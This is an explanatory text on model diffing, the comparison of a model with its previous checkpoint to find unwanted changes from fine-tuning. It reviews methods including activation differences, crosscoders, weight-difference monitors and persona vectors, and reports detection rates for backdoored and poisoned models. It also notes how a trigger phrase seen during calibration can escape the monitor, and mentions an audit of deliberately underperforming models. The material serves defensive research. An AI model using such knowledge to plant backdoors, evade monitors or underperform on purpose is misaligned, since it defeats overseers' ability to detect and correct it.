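A check has to finish before the next update, or its result will describe a network no longer in use. If engineers release each checkpoint immediately and the check takes one hour of a five-hour cycle, users spend a fifth of their time with an unchecked model. If the check takes six hours, the model they use is always unchecked. Engineers can instead hold each release until its checks are complete, but then the slowest compulsory check limits how often the model can change.

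Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate again after each update, and scoring 1,000 stored prompts is quick enough to do before every release. Duan would also have fine-tuning trigger a new check by default, using predictions of failure to decide which monitors to check first. Dingeto argues that monitoring a network still in training requires an explicit recalibration procedure.

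The amount of training is a poor guide to when to check frozen thresholds. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on three collections of text for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the thresholds were least accurate after 25 steps in all three cases. A team that skipped the check after short updates would have missed the largest errors. The content of the training data mattered more, with errors five to seven times as large after training on safety data as after training on general instruction-following. Each result comes from a single training run.

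People can't review a trusted set every five hours, but the anchor sets a deadline for their review. If its limit is 10 and no update moves the model by more than 0.29, the model can't reach the limit in fewer than 35 updates, which take about a week at one every five hours. A two-day review would have to begin by the fifth day, or the firm would have to stop updating until the review was finished.

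## Comparing a model with its previous version before trusting it again

People who review an update usually have the previous checkpoint and the training data, which the detector lacks. If comparing the two checkpoints reveals both changes from last Sunday's update (the two-currency refunds and the attacker's phrase) and gives some indication of what each does, the firm can decide which it wants before approving a new baseline.

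Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Most of their experiments compare a model before and after one round of fine-tuning.

### Activation differences on the same text

The simplest comparison runs the same text through both checkpoints and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of web text. They took activations from a middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences at each position *j*:

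*δ*ⱼ = average over texts *x* of [*h*ⱼ(*x*; *w*₁) − *h*ⱼ(*x*; *w*₀)]

Here *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the weights before and after the update. The result is a list of numbers, which two methods turn into words. The first inserts *δ*ⱼ into the model's activations while it reads a prompt that repeats words in pairs, which leads it to output words related to whatever *δ*ⱼ represents. The second adds *δ*ⱼ to the activations while the model answers unrelated requests, which exaggerates what the fine-tuning added. One model had learned false facts about baking. With the first method, it output words such as "culinary". With the second, it was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and began to describe a method for baking cakes.

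The researchers tested 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow such as false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of a model. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't see the results did so for 39 percent. Details were harder to identify, and even the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 on only 30 percent of the models.

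A list of stock-market words shows that an update affected how a model handles finance, but to see that the change is bad, someone has to read the exaggerated answers and notice that they push people towards reckless investments. Averaging over random web text may also miss a mechanism that responds only to the attacker's phrase, since the phrase is unlikely to occur there. The comparison would then reveal the mechanism only if the training had also changed how the model processes other text.

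### Narrow and broad training

Narrow fine-tuning seems to leave unusually clear traces. If every training document is about baking, a network can lower its loss by becoming biased towards baking on every input. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ*ⱼ with the same component from the original model. The model then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and in two of three cases it predicted ordinary text better.

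Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding even 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 documents of false facts clearly weakened them, and with equal amounts of each, the agents averaged no more than 2 out of 5. One model also learned the false facts less firmly. But models trained on a mixture of harmful advice and ordinary chats still misbehaved about as often as before, so a weaker trace doesn't always mean a weaker behaviour.

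Broad training left even fewer recognisable traces. The researchers found few or none from chat training when they compared three base models with their chat versions. They then compared two base models with chat versions that had also been narrowly fine-tuned, and the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. A burst of narrow training might therefore stand out even when the model is compared with an anchor many updates old. A few planted examples in a week of ordinary conversations probably wouldn't stand out, because the other conversations would dilute them.

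Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed data by comparing outputs instead of activations. At each position in ordinary text, they listed the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared on the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with deliberately planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

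They can also group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, one group was about baking and another about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The same method might put the two-currency refunds and the attacker's phrase in separate groups, but it would list them in the same way as the harmless headings.

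Models that behave alike can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The results of four interpretability methods still varied greatly with the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers built it into the model's original preference training, where the model learns which of two answers people prefer, than when they added it afterwards. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

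The refund network trains on whatever customers wrote that week, which is closer to these mixed and integrated cases than to 40,000 documents about cakes. So a comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing important changed.

### Shared feature dictionaries

A single average can blend several changes together. Crosscoders try to separate them. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once, with one shared list of features. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the two sets of activations as

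*h*(*x*; *w*₀) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ  and  *h*(*x*; *w*₁) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*′ⱼ

*f*ⱼ(*x*) is how active feature *j* is on input *x*, and it is the same for both models. The vectors *d*ⱼ and *d*′ⱼ are the feature's directions in the old and new model. If *d*ⱼ and *d*′ⱼ are equally long, both models use the feature. If *d*ⱼ has length zero, the feature looks new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. To keep few features active, the original training method adds a penalty of *f*ⱼ × (length of *d*ⱼ + length of *d*′ⱼ). If the old model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink *d*ⱼ to zero even though the old model has the feature.

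The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2*f*ⱼ to the penalty. Two features that are always active together, one with a length of 1 in the old model only and the other with a length of 1 in the new model only, add *f*ⱼ each, for the same total. The crosscoder may therefore represent a concept that both models share as one feature that disappeared and another that appeared.

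Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them also explained the base model's activations. Another training method, BatchTopK, replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch. When checked the same way, most of the chat-only features it found were specific to the chat model. They included features for questions about the model's own emotions, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal.

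To see whether these features mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. At the start of a response, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6 percent. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as all its features together, so an unwanted mechanism could lie in that part.

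A crosscoder also can't tell a new feature from an old one whose encoding has changed, a limit that Minder and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. It adds that even a real difference doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

Ordinary crosscoders have the opposite problem with narrow updates. A feature that is rarely active contributes little to the overall error, so the crosscoder uses its capacity on common features and misses the rare one. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 percent of the dictionary for features that differ between the models and train them to predict the difference in activations. In each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they found at least one feature that changed the fine-tuned behaviour when strengthened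 or weakened. The best of the older crosscoders they tried did this for six.

They report no false positives "at the method level", but they define a false positive as a model for which the method finds no working feature, which most people would call a miss. A more useful check compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the features had almost equal lengths in both copies, so the method doesn't find differences where none exist. But identical copies also have no drift, so a harder test would use an update that changed only the encoding.

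In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening that feature in the original model, which normally behaved well, made it misbehave too. As with the harmful tendencies that Loos and Eberle studied, the update had apparently made the model use something it already contained. The researchers learned that the feature was harmful by reading the texts that activated it most, which included speculative investment advice and exploitative role-play.

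### The main directions of the weight difference

Activation comparisons depend on the text that engineers choose. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead. Subtracting the old weight matrix of a layer from the new one gives Δ*W*, and for an input activation *a* the layer's output changes by Δ*W a*. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate parts, ordered by size:

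Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in which the update changed the layer's output, and *σ*ᵢ is the size of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the new model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. If a later input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, they flag the input and widen the range to include the new value.

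The false-positive rate falls as more normal inputs widen the ranges. If normal inputs arrive in random order, the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high in any one direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a model with 32 layers, *t* is 1,280, so guaranteeing a rate of 1 percent would take 256,000 normal inputs.

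These are the results on models with backdoors and on models that developers had trained to forget or avoid certain subjects:

| What the fine-tuning did | Anomalous cases flagged | False-positive rate on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from full fine-tuning (three types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from LoRA (four of five types) | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor from LoRA (fifth type) | 67% | 0.2% |
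| Backdoor from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Blocking harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

On the five models with poisoned feedback, a simpler alarm based on the size of the activation difference between the old and new models caught from 11.5 to 97.4 percent of triggered prompts, so knowing the directions of change clearly helped.

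The trigger words for the LoRA backdoor with the low score included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this widened the ranges. Detection was much better with other trigger words. If the attacker's phrase occurs while the firm is setting the ranges, the monitor may later fail to flag it. The same can happen after a correct alarm, because the flagged input widens the range for the next input.

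This monitor is close to a mechanistic anomaly detector, and it uses the old checkpoint to determine which changes to examine. But learning a useful skill also changes the weights, so the monitor could flag the first refund involving two currencies just as it flags the attacker's phrase.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit public models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B one. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour.

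### Following a trait chosen in advance

None of these comparisons shows by itself which changes are bad. Developers can define a bad change by naming a trait they don't want, such as flattery. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits as directions in a model's activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups, and developers can build it automatically from just a description of the trait.

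Engineers can check whether an update has strengthened the trait by measuring how far the average activation has moved along the trait's direction. Suppose the vector *v* for flattery is (3, 4), with length 5. If the average moves by (0.6, 0.8), its movement along *v* is (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 1. If it moves by (−0.8, 0.6), the total distance is the same, but its movement along *v* is zero.

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to spot a problem before training starts. They run the old network on the answers in the new training data and on its own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the flattery direction than the network's own, training on them will probably make the network more flattering.

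This method separates wanted from unwanted change more directly than the others, because a person made that judgement when choosing the trait. But like a probe, the direction can become outdated as the model changes, and nobody would think to define a trait for approving refund requests that contain one particular phrase.

### What reviewers still have to interpret

Reviewers can use the training data to trace a change to its cause. If a comparison turns up the attacker's phrase, they can search the week's conversations for it and find out who wrote the ones that contain it. They can then retrain the previous checkpoint without those conversations. If the mechanism no longer appears, they have good evidence of where it came from and a version of the update without it.

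Reading the training data alone is less reliable than comparing the models. Between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled from OLMo's training data were political, but they found no political directions in its weights. Only about 0.1 percent of the examples were about prompts for the image generator Midjourney, yet three directions were about them. One of the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. A reviewer could have read every list without finding any mention of cats, but the agent that saw the activation differences identified the preference without prompting the model.

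Reviewers can also get the answer wrong. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Language models used as reviewers can disagree with each other. When three of them judged which words were relevant to a model's fine-tuning, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though they had a description of what the model had learned, which reviewers of a real update wouldn't have.

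The vault's owners could catch a theft without knowing what any part of the network stood for. To approve an update, however, someone has to work out what its new or stronger features do and then decide whether the firm wants them. This gives up much of the original promise, but less than interpreting the whole network would, because reviewers need to understand only what changed. Once they have approved the new baseline, the detector can again judge individual outputs without interpretation until the next update. At Cursor's fastest pace for Composer, reviewers would have to interpret almost five updates a day, and Kassem and colleagues' method alone involves training a new dictionary on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models.
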